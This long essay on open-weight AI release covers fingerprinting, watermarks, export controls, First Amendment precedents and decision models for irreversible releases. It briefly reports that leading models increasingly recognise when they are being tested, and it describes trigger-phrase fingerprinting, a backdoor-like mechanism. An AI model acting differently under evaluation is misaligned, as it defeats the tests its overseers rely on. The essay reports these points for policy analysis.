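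A developer might avoid the problem by training a model so that its sensitive abilities sit in a separate part, then leaving that part out of the public release. People who download the weights could not unlock abilities that the file doesn't contain. The developer could still offer the complete model to approved customers as a hosted service, and could switch that service off. So far researchers have shown this approach only at small scale.

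### Fingerprints that trace copies

A fingerprint can help a host recognise a model, but it can't stop anyone from using the model. Unlike the file hashes in the Civitai case, a fingerprint that survived changes to the model would let Hugging Face detect modified copies of a withdrawn model.

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), by Xu, Wang and colleagues, describes one way to identify a disguised copy of a model. The publisher trains the model to give a particular odd answer to a secret phrase, and can later send that phrase to any chatbot it suspects is a copy. In tests on 11 models, the models usually still gave the answer after further training by users who didn't know about it.

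Watermarks in a model's output have a worse record. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words that a detector with the right key can recognise. Hosted services can add one as they generate each answer, but someone running the weights themselves can skip that step, so the pattern has to be built into the weights. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing methods survive ordinary changes such as compression, further training and merging with another model, and found that they were not durable. In December 2025, Zhao, Wu and Block proposed a method that rewards the model during training for producing a detectable pattern and penalises it for writing worse. They reported that the pattern survived rewording and some further training. According to the framework, people can defeat all these marks with some effort, but the marks make anonymous misuse harder.

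Fingerprints would be most useful for restricted releases like the first LLaMA, where a different mark in each approved researcher's copy might have deterred the leaker. But when an owner runs a copy privately, nobody else can check its fingerprint, because they can't send it the secret phrase or see what it writes.

### Weights that run only on approved hardware

Of these proposals, locking weights to approved hardware comes closest to a real recall. The developer would publish encrypted weights, and only approved chips could decrypt them, after checking that the user had permission. If the developer withdrew permission, the copies would still exist but would no longer work, which is the fifth meaning of withdrawal.

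The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes early designs in which the chip manages the keys and some or all of the parameters in the file stay encrypted. It calls them conceptually promising but says nobody has yet demonstrated them on a leading model.

A locked model would have the same weakness as DVDs, since each approved chip has to decrypt the weights to use them. Chips are harder to open than DVD software, but anyone who extracted the decrypted weights from one could publish them as an ordinary file that runs anywhere. The developer could then change the keys for its next model, as the film industry did for new discs, but that would not affect the weights already published.

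The lock would also take away much of what people want from open weights. With a locked model, Hugging Face would have needed someone's permission to analyse the July attack on its systems. Developers who want wide adoption have little reason to add such a lock while rivals publish without one. A lock on future models would also not affect Kimi K3, which its holders can already run on any suitable hardware they rent.

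## Laws and court rulings on stopping publication in advance

A government that can't recall published weights can only stop developers from publishing them in the first place or regulate the companies whose chips, servers and websites people need to use them. In the United States, stopping publication raises a free speech problem under the First Amendment, and the main precedents are the lawsuits over encryption and DeCSS. Those precedents don't apply in China, whose rules matter a great deal because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

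### Why courts distrust licences to publish

A prior restraint stops someone from publishing, whereas most laws on speech punish people after they publish. If a newspaper prints a libel, the victim can sue, and a judge rules on an article the public can already read. Under a licensing system, an official decides before publication, and the public may never learn what the official refused. American courts therefore presume that a prior restraint is unconstitutional unless the government shows otherwise.

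The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) applied this presumption to software. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it, its source code, and English instructions that translated the code almost word for word. The State Department told him he needed an export licence for all three, although it later said the paper did not need one. Bernstein sued in 1995 and won in the appeals court by two votes to one.

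The majority objected to how much power the rules gave officials. The Commerce Department, which had taken over encryption licensing by then, could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. The judges called this standard "little better than no constraint at all". Officials had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant could appeal only within the department, and no court could review the final decision. The government promised that officials wouldn't discriminate against particular ideas. The judges replied that people censor themselves when an official has this much discretion, even if the official never abuses it.

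These are all faults in one licensing system. A system with a clear standard, a short deadline and a right to go to court would avoid most of them.

### Bernstein, Junger and Corley on code as speech

Bernstein's argument worked only if code counts as speech. The majority held that source code does, because programmers write it partly for other people to read. A computer can't run it until another program translates it into object code, a string of ones and zeros. The government said it was regulating only what Snuffle did, but the majority thought this ignored the people who read the code.

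That opinion no longer has legal force. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the appeals court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back without a ruling. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict, but in 2003 the trial judge held that he lacked standing, the right to bring the case. Programmers still summarise the withdrawn opinion as "code is speech", and other courts have continued to cite it.

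The Sixth Circuit's ruling in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code but said an electronic copy would need a licence. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. They did not strike down the export rules, but sent the case back to a lower court to consider the newly relaxed version.

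The judges also said that national security can outweigh free speech, and that a court should consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons. But the government has to show that the harm is real and that its rule will reduce it "in a direct and material way". This is much easier to show before publication. Judge Kaplan found reasons to ban DeCSS after it had spread, but officials defending a ban on a file with thousands of mirrors would struggle to meet this test.

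The DeCSS appeal, *Universal v Corley*, drew the clearest distinction between code as expression and code as function. The judges accepted that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel, however few people could read it. They also compared programs with recipes, which are speech even though they call for an oven. But a recipe has no effect until somebody reads it, understands it and cooks, while a program can take effect after one click. The court therefore held that DeCSS had both an expressive and a functional part, and that the law targeted only the functional part. A ban on skeleton keys would likewise be valid even if some keys had slogans engraved on them.

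The test the government must pass depends on whether a law restricts speech because of its content. If it does, the government needs a compelling reason and must use the least restrictive means available. If the law is aimed at something else and restricts speech only incidentally, a substantial reason is enough, provided the law doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. The order against DeCSS passed this easier test.

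### Whether weights are speech

The source code for training a model is much like Bernstein's Snuffle, and a developer who publishes it has a strong claim to First Amendment protection. The weights are harder to classify. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they are not speech because nobody uses them to communicate. Someone who knows a little programming can follow the code for a toy model in minutes, but even an expert can't interpret its weights, which are a list of numbers, without running the model or analysing it with special tools. On this view weights resemble object code, which the Bernstein majority expressly left out of its ruling. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

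The opposing view draws on the same cases. In a 2024 joint comment to the US government, a group led by Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, warned that export controls on publishing weights might unconstitutionally hinder scientific discussion. Rozenshtein was answering this comment. CDT (2024) also said that the government might have to tailor any rules on open models to the First Amendment. Junger's case supports this side because researchers learn by studying and altering weights, and often can't check one another's results without them. The Corley judges' remark that a work need not be easy to read also supports it.

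Rozenshtein has a good reply to the claim that weights are speech simply because people can study them. He uses an example from the law professor Orin Kerr. The best way to learn how a new padlock works is to take one apart, but that doesn't make a padlock speech. Almost any object conveys information about itself, so if that were enough, the First Amendment would cover almost everything.

Rozenshtein accepts two exceptions. A developer might publish weights mainly as a protest against regulation, and that message would have some protection. A ban might also violate the rights of people who want to use a model. Rozenshtein compares this to video games, which the government can't take off the market even though their object code has no protection of its own. He thinks the second exception rarely matters, because most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. But a hosted service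 is a poor substitute for people who need to run a model without a provider seeing what they type, such as journalists working with leaked documents.

The Corley distinction could make it less important whether weights are speech, because even if they are, a rule based on what a model does would probably face only the easier test. A model that breaks into computers by itself is quite similar to DeCSS in this respect. Restricting a model because it helps with biological weapons is harder for the government to defend, because the model writes an explanation that a person then has to understand and carry out in a laboratory, which is closer to a recipe. If the government banned the weights because of what the model might explain, a court could decide that the ban was aimed at content and apply the stricter test. The government might still win, since preventing a pandemic is among the most compelling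 reasons for a restriction, but it would have to show that no less restrictive measure would work.

The New Jersey gun-file case may matter more in practice than these older rulings. The appeals court required Defense Distributed to explain what its code expressed before it would consider the First Amendment. A laboratory that publishes weights with a paper, so that others can test its findings, could probably meet that requirement more easily than someone who uploads only a file. If the Supreme Court takes the case, its ruling could also affect model weights.

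### A licence with speech protections

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible, because the system would then have a good chance of surviving if a court later decides that weights are speech. Giving developers a deadline for licensing decisions and a right of appeal would place little burden on the government even if the court decides otherwise.

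Those protections would have to correct the faults in the Snuffle rules. The law would need to state which dangerous abilities justify a refusal, so that officials couldn't refuse a model because they disliked its maker. It would also need to require a quick decision. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must either issue a licence within a short fixed period or go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. Under a similar licence for weights, a developer might submit its test results, and the agency could then have 30 days to ask a judge to block the release. If it didn't, the developer could publish.

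Such a system would suit large models better than it suited encryption, because the few companies able to train a leading model usually plan its release well in advance, while a programmer could post an encryption program the evening it was finished. Regulators in other industries already work this way, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* offers aircraft certification and the staged approval of new drugs as templates.

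A clear standard can still be impossible to meet. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) gives the example of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required safety certification and imposed obligations that continued after release. The developer of an open-weight model can't fulfil such obligations once other people have copies, so the bill would in effect have banned the release of some leading models. Nobel and colleagues contrast this with the earlier disputes, in which governments targeted narrow kinds of code, such as strong encryption, and never came close to outlawing open-source software in general.

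Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* was written by people who disagreed about whether SB 1047 was a good bill but agreed that the free-speech case against it was weak. A court might thus have let California impose a requirement that no open-weight developer could meet. A fairer licence would depend on tests of the weights at release, such as the worst-case retraining that OpenAI carried out on gpt-oss, rather than on control that the developer is about to give up.

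### The US rule of January 2025

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued a short-lived export rule specifically for model weights. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), it covered models trained with at least $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. It did not cover weights that their developer had published, so a company would have needed a licence to send a large closed model's weights to a foreign partner, but apparently not to publish them.

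This exemption follows from the way US export law generally treats published information, though it looks perverse as a safety measure. The encryption rules of the 1990s departed from that treatment by denying encryption programs the exemption given to other publicly available software, which is why Junger needed permission to post his. The 2025 rule could have denied the exemption to weights in the same way, but deliberately did not.

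The drafters also let the threshold rise with the most advanced open model. According to National Law Review, the rule did not cover any closed model trained with fewer operations than that model. Someone who trained an open model further needed a licence only if the extra training exceeded $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations or a quarter of what the most advanced open model had taken, whichever was higher. If that model had taken $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, closed models below that figure would have been uncontrolled, and anyone could have added up to $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations to an open model without a licence. The drafters evidently accepted that guarding a closed model served little purpose once something similar was public. But this approach also meant that a single release, even by a foreign company, could lift the controls on a whole class of closed models.

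The threshold was also high. Kimi K3 probably took around $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, based on a rough estimate from its size. If that is right, it used a fifth of the threshold, and an American company could have sent the weights of a similar model abroad without a licence even if it had never published them.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, saying it "stifled American innovation". This left US export law with no specific category for weights, which became important a year later.

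### Whether using a hosted model is an export

In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required treating access to a hosted model as an export. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that it is one. Under the export regulations, a company that shows controlled source code or technology to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's country. This "deemed export" requires a "release", which usually means that the foreigner obtains the technology itself or learns how it works. A person who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the weights, design or source code.

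Earlier rules support this reading. In 2016 the department said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. However, if Anthropic's own foreign employees handle the weights directly, that probably is a release.

The government's best reply is that a rival could collect enough of a model's answers to train a copy, a process called distillation, so access gives away part of the technology. The essay compares this to reconstructing source code from object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes do that with great effort, but the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. If that possibility isn't enough to make sharing object code a release, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation shouldn't be enough to make access to a model one. This is a strong argument about the wording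 of the regulations, but it is weaker as an argument about the danger, because distilling a model may be much easier than reconstructing a large program.

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the broader case for the government, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a leading AI model, with both civilian and military uses, is exactly the kind of thing they exist for. But that is mainly an argument about what the law should cover. The department's letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in specified countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that particular answers from a model could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to make controlled goods. This would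 avoid the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. However, the letter restricted the models as a whole and didn't identify any such answers.

A company sued over the directive on 23 June, and the US government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether access to a hosted model is an export. If a court ruled that it is not, the government would lose its quickest way to switch off hosted models, the only kind anyone can fully recall. Congress could restore that power with a new law.

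### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit the export of core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data. An analyst quoted there said that "core" large models are prohibited and "important" ones restricted. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the additions also include AI for generating malicious code and for finding software vulnerabilities.

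The draft would not apply to technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so it would not cover weights that a Chinese company had published before the new catalogue took effect. The commerce ministry said that companies could qualify for easier treatment, including automatic licensing, for new exports of open-source AI technology.

The ministry's explanations, as Yicai reports them, leave some doubt about the first publication of new weights. If a model contains none of the listed technologies, its developer should be able to publish it freely. If it contains a restricted technology, publication would presumably count as an export that needs a licence, though perhaps an automatic one. A prohibited technology should rule out publication. But a developer might argue that posting the weights puts them in the public domain and so makes them exempt. If the rule allowed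 this exemption, it would never stop a release, so the final text needs to address the argument.

The rules on access over the internet are clearer. Foreigners could use a Chinese model through an app, a website, a subscription service or an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another) without export controls. Small models that run on a user's own device would also be exempt. Installing a large model on a foreign customer's machines could require a licence. The terms would be easier for a Chinese company that runs the model abroad on its own cloud.

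| | US rule of January 2025 | US directive of June 2026 | Chinese draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Exempt | Not at issue, since Anthropic kept its weights private | Licence for restricted technology, possibly automatic |
| Sending unpublished weights abroad | Licence for the largest models | Licence for the two models named | Licence or ban, depending on the technology |
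| Foreigners using the model online | Not covered | Licence, on a disputed legal basis | Not covered |
| Status | Withdrawn in May 2025 | Lifted on 30 June 2026 | Open for comment until 15 November 2026 |

The Chinese approach suits the limits of recall better than the American directive did, because it concentrates on transfers that nobody can reverse and leaves alone online access, which a provider can cut off later. The Chinese government is also the only one with direct legal power over Moonshot and Alibaba before they publish. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that officials had already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

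It is less clear whether Beijing would use this power to prevent harm. The ministry mentioned the misuse of AI for malicious software, but the draft also covers solar-cell manufacturing, and Chinese companies have gained many foreign customers by publishing their models. Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, before any final rule, so officials can at least learn of some releases in advance.

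### Suppliers that a government can still reach

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work afterward, but only at the right chokepoints. The four plausible chokepoints differ a good deal in what they can achieve.

The most familiar controls are on chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted sales of American AI chips to data centres run by third parties in countries under an arms embargo, and began requiring licences for five more countries, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Such controls affect making models far more than using them. Training Kimi K3 probably took about 13 million chip-hours, at least 6,500 times the 600 to 2,000 needed to generate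 ten million tokens with it. A government might notice a company that needs thousands of chips for months, but it is unlikely to notice every group that needs 32 for a weekend. Chip controls are therefore mainly a way to delay the next model, before anyone has weights to publish.

Even that effect is disputed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that developers can also improve models with more efficient algorithms and designs, and that the controls limited the Chinese company DeepSeek's computing resources but didn't stop it from building highly competitive open models. A contributor to Just Security argues that controls can gain time but can't determine who leads in AI when open weights spread improvements around the world.

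Cloud companies are a better place to control use, because they can close a customer's account in minutes. The US government has also begun to use them to restrict access, through a new regulation on China's remote use of advanced computing. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) discusses this regulation. A rule that made cloud companies check the identity of anyone renting enough chips to run Kimi K3 would inconvenience few people and make anonymous misuse of the largest models harder. It would not affect smaller models that fit on a gaming card, and it would become less effective as hardware improved.

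Websites that host models, such as Hugging Face, could remove a file from public view or refuse to accept it. Lawfare reports that American politicians have discussed making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. A host that faces heavy damages for one mistake will probably delete any model it has doubts about, including lawful ones. Kaplan limited his ban on links to DeCSS because of a similar danger. A rule for hosts could also be limited, so that it applies only after an official has identified the model.

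Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are also "on the table". Sanctions could cut Moonshot off from American customers and banks, but it is doubtful that they would work against the weights themselves. The sanctions law bars the government from restricting "informational materials", and a developer would surely argue that published weights qualify. The Tornado Cash ruling is another obstacle, because it limited the same law to property that someone can own and exclude others from.

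Restrictions on government purchasing are the easiest controls to defend in court, because a customer may generally choose what to buy. A ban on certain models in government systems protects those systems and discourages contractors from using the models elsewhere, but it has no effect on criminals. The US Defense Department considered a similar ban on open-source software about two decades ago, but the research organisation it consulted advised against it.

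### Whether the rules bind only the law-abiding

Critics say that all these measures mainly burden people who were never a threat. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads them, which would destroy open access and hold back American companies while doing little about foreign risks or misuse at home. A writer for Tech Policy Press adds that broad restrictions may drive developers to countries with looser rules and leave the government knowing less about where models go. In the June shutdown, for example, every customer lost access to Fable 5, although the government had accused hardly any of them of anything.

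Supporters reply that imperfect controls can still be useful. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours export controls, argues that closing the right chokepoints raises China's costs and slows its development of leading models. The encryption controls of the 1990s are some evidence that imperfect controls can cause delay, since they held back the use of strong encryption for years even though PGP circulated freely.

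The critics are mostly right about rules addressed to users, since someone planning a crime with a downloaded model won't be deterred by a licence condition or an export form. But a criminal who needs 32 data-centre chips usually has to rent them from a company that obeys the law, so a rule for that company also affects people who would ignore a rule addressed to them. Rules can also work before publication, because the companies able to train a leading model have offices, investors and staff who want to avoid prison. A licence requirement would bind nearly all such companies in the country that imposed it.

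The harder problem is that other countries may not require a licence to publish. If the United States required one and China did not, American developers would wait for approval while anyone could download a comparable Chinese model. Licensing would then prevent harm only from models clearly more capable than any already published elsewhere.

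## How irreversibility should affect a decision to release

A licensing agency or developer has to decide on a release before anyone has seen its effects. People who urge caution often make a four-step argument based on the history of released code.

1. Nobody can recall a file once many people have copied it.
2. Model weights are files, and people quickly copy the popular ones.
3. Some weights could help people do grave harm.
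4. The decision to publish such weights therefore has to be right the first time.

The cases from PGP to WizardLM-2 support the claims about recall and copying, because nobody managed to remove every copy of a widely shared file.

The claim about grave harm is more open to dispute. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), from an agency of the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence either to recommend that the government restrict open weights or to rule out ever doing so. The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger now, because the best closed models can already exploit real software flaws and open models have recently trailed them by only a few months. If that gap persists, someone will probably publish weights with roughly this ability in 2027. There is less public evidence on biological weapons.

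Even if all of this is true, the conclusion holds only if the release adds to the harm people could do anyway and nobody can contain that harm by other means, such as patching the flaws a model exploits. Even then, it is a reason for a developer to decide carefully, not to refuse. A developer can later publish a model it wrongly withheld, but can't take back one it wrongly published. Judge Davis compared the two mistakes this way when he kept Defense Distributed's files offline. But withholding can do permanent damage too. If a hospital loses its records in an attack that an open model would have helped it prevent, publishing the model later doesn't restore them.

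### Earlier alarms that proved exaggerated

Earlier releases prompted similar warnings. Officials said strong encryption would endanger national security, film companies feared for the DVD market, and Cody Wilson expected the Liberator to make gun control unworkable. In each case, the harm in the first years was far smaller than predicted.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) reply in *Beyond the Binary* that the lack of a catastrophe from open models so far "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". This goes slightly too far, since every harmless release is some evidence of safety, though weak. If each of three releases had a 10% chance of causing a disaster, there would still be a 73% chance ($0.9^3$) that none of them did. Thirty harmless releases would be much more reassuring, because at a 10% risk each, the chance of no disaster would be only 4%. But they would be reassuring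 about the next release only if it resembled them, and developers keep publishing more capable models.

The older files also had a limited worst case. DeCSS could cost the studios money but couldn't injure anyone, and a Liberator fired one shot at a time. We can't infer much from their mild histories about a file that could help someone start an epidemic. Printed guns caught on slowly, so a lack of harm soon after a release is little reassurance about later harm.

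The objection does show that officials and companies tend to overestimate a danger when controlling it suits them. Past false alarms are therefore a good reason to lower one's estimate of how likely a disaster is, but much less reason to lower one's estimate of how bad it would be.

### The value of waiting to learn more

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out how irreversibility should affect a decision when the outcome is uncertain. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) explains the idea with a tract of land. An owner who develops the land can't undo it, but if she preserves it this year, she can still develop it next year. If she will know more about the benefits by then, preserving the land has an extra value, called option value, that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves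 out.

An invented example shows how this applies to a model. Suppose publishing it has a 90% chance of doing good worth 10 and a 10% chance of doing harm worth 200, in arbitrary units. The expected value of publishing now is

$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 200 = -11$$

so the developer should keep the model private. If a recall could hold the loss to 20, the expected value would be $9 - 2 = 7$. The ability to recall would make the release worthwhile even though the chance of harm is the same.

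Suppose the developer can't recall the model but can wait to find out whether it is safe, and publish only if it is. Waiting reduces the benefit from 10 to 8. The expected value is then $0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 0 = 7.2$, slightly better than publishing now and being able to recall the model.

The answer changes if someone else has already published an equally capable model. Most of the harm would happen anyway, and this release might add a loss of only 10. Publishing now would then be worth $9 - 1 = 8$, which is more than waiting is worth.

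| | Publish now | Wait, then publish only if safe |
|---|---|---|
| No recall, loss of 200 | −11 | 7.2 |
| Recall limits the loss to 20 | 7 | 7.2 |
| Equal model already public, added loss of 10 | 8 | 7.2 |

If $p$ is the probability of harm, $L$ the loss and $c$ the benefit lost by waiting, then waiting beats publishing now whenever

$$p \times L > (1 - p) \times c$$

With a 10% chance of harm and a waiting cost of 2, waiting is better if the loss would be above 18. If the loss would be 200, waiting is better at any probability of harm above about 1%. At that loss, someone who lowers their risk estimate from 10% to 2% because of past false alarms should still wait.

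Fisher's formula for the option value, adapted to this example, compares two ways of deciding next year. Let $R$ be the value of publishing then, which is either 8 or −200, and let not publishing be worth 0:

$$\text{option value} = E[\max(R, 0)] - \max(E[R], 0)$$

Here $E$ means the probability-weighted average. The first term, 7.2, is the expected value of deciding after learning the truth. The second is the expected value of deciding on today's information, which is 0 because $E[R]$ is −12.8 and the developer would not publish. The option value is therefore 7.2. It can never be negative, and it doesn't depend on the developer disliking risk. When an equal model is already public, the option value shrinks to 1 and the average loss from waiting is 1.8, so publishing now is better.

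Fisher stresses that the option to postpone is valuable only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. A developer who delays a release by six months without running tests just loses six months of benefits. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the hosted version, which left little time to see how people misused it.

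The example also assumes that the developer learns the truth for certain. If its tests catch only half of all dangerous models, waiting and publishing whatever passes is worth $7.2 - 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 200 = -2.8$, which is worse than never publishing. Tests would have to catch at least 64% of dangerous models for the release to be worthwhile. That may be hard, because leading models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

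*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) models a firm that can, in any period, either publish its AI model irreversibly or keep it closed and decide again later. The firm gains less from staying closed when open competitors are better, because customers won't pay for a model that is barely better than a free one. A real company may therefore publish because a rival has caught up, even if it has learned nothing new about the dangers.

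### Numbers that nobody has

The invented figures make the decision look easier than it is. Nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster by counting past ones, and people disagree about how large the loss would be. NTIA noted that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model's weights might appear only after someone had released a model with the same capabilities. A government that waits for proof of harm may therefore get it too late.

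Developers also can't easily tell whom they would delay by withholding a model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models three groups: sophisticated adversaries such as states, opportunists who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get, and defenders. A state that can't download a model may steal the weights or train a copy on a hosted model's answers. A defender such as a small hospital probably can't do either. Withholding the model could therefore leave the hospital without it for longer than the state.

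Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate $\lambda$ per year, so the chance that it still has none after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. With the paper's illustrative rates, the adversary takes about 1.05 years on average to find one and the defender about 1.43. After one year, the chance of still lacking a substitute is 39% for the adversary and 50% for the defender. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it helps the defender somewhat more than the adversary, but it helps opportunists most, because they would otherwise have had almost no chance of getting something similar.

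Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs. Publishing with safeguards was best in 44% of them and permanent hosting in 18%. The figure for permanent hosting rose to 32% with wider input ranges and fell to 8% with narrower ones. The percentages mostly reflect the input values chosen by Commey, who warns against reading them as probabilities.

The paper lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long each side takes to find a substitute, how long defenders need to turn access into working protection, and how much harm would come from attackers who could not act without a public release. Until someone measures them, calculations like these can't settle whether to publish a particular model. They are more useful for finding where people disagree. In the example with a loss of 200, two people who put the chance of disaster at 0.5% and 5% should make opposite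 decisions even if they agree about everything else.

One compromise is to give selected defenders the model before everyone else. With Commey's basic figures, a representative defender needs about five months on average to put protection in place, and a one-year head start works about 70% of the time. If the defender needs two years on average and the adversary finds a substitute in three months, the same head start works only 11% of the time. A longer one would hardly help, because the adversary usually finds a substitute before the defender has protection in place.

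### When the most optimistic developer decides

A careful decision by one developer may not matter much if several others could publish a similar model. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when each member of a group can act alone, the group will take harmful steps too often, even if every member wants only the common good. Each member estimates the value of a step with some error, and one positive estimate is enough for the step to happen, so the result depends on the most optimistic member rather than the average one.

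If developers' errors in judging a release are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes rises with the number of developers. Suppose the release has a true value of −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each developer then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the release worthwhile and publishing it. The chance that at least one publishes is about 50% with four developers and 82% with ten.

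Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem is milder when people can undo the action. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, believing that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have brought in rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits, like copies of a file, multiplied beyond anyone's control.

The assumption of independent errors is too strong for AI developers. They read the same research and use many of the same tests, so ten companies may in effect make only three or four separate judgments, which would make a mistake less likely than the formula suggests. But the formula also assumes that developers care only about the common good. A company that gains customers by publishing has a reason to believe that publishing is safe, which makes a mistake more likely.

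A developer can allow for the unilateralist's curse by asking why it is more willing to publish than its peers. In one version of the model, each developer should publish only if its estimate of the net benefit exceeds 0.54 when there are two developers, or 1 when there are four, rather than whenever the estimate is above zero. Developers could also share their evidence or agree to accept a majority vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference the following year could agree on guidelines.

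AI companies could in principle do the same, since few of them can train a leading model, but they work in rival countries. Bostrom and colleagues point out that obeying national laws only moves the problem to the level of countries, because the country with the most favourable view of an action is the most likely to allow it.

The main objection is that unilateral action has often done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it isn't clear whether the world would have been better off if everyone had followed their advice. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, goes further and argues that unilateralism has mostly been beneficial. Philip Zimmermann's release of PGP would be a good example.

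Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in earlier centuries may have been too deferential for other reasons, so some extra boldness helped. Both points are probably partly right, but the worst harm that Ellsberg and Zimmermann risked was also limited. Even if acting alone has often turned out well when the stakes were small, it can still be a bad policy when a mistake could kill a great many people.

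### Comparing each release with the last

After the most optimistic developer has published, the others can prevent less harm by holding back. Marginal risk measures the harm they can still prevent. Using it in the example changes the value of publishing now from −11 to 8. NTIA used marginal risk so that the government wouldn't restrict open models more tightly than other technologies with similar risks and benefits. But NTIA also warned that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to release another.

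Judging each release only by its marginal risk can let small risks add up to a large one. Suppose developers accept any release that adds no more than half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster. If ten developers publish in turn and each adds half a point to the existing risk, every release passes the test, but the yearly chance of disaster rises by five points without anyone having decided to accept that increase.

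*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "boiling frog" effect. It found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, allowed for comparing their own models' risks with those of competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI had written that they might relax their safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor had caused more deaths. They also note that some harms grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe model can add to the harm even if it is no more capable than the first.

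The comparison is riskier when an open model's developer uses a hosted model as the baseline, because only the hosted model can be withdrawn, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. Suppose a developer had released an open model equal to Fable 5 on 11 June 2026, arguing that customers could already use Fable 5 online. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off the next day, but the open model would still have been available. An added loss of only 10, as in the example, is therefore plausible only if the existing model is itself open. Hosted models are also easier to monitor, so people can do less with them unobserved.

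*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* suggests that developers say which baseline they use. Comparing a model with the most dangerous ones already available shows what one more release would change, while comparing it with a fixed point, such as the technology of 2023, shows how far the total risk has risen.

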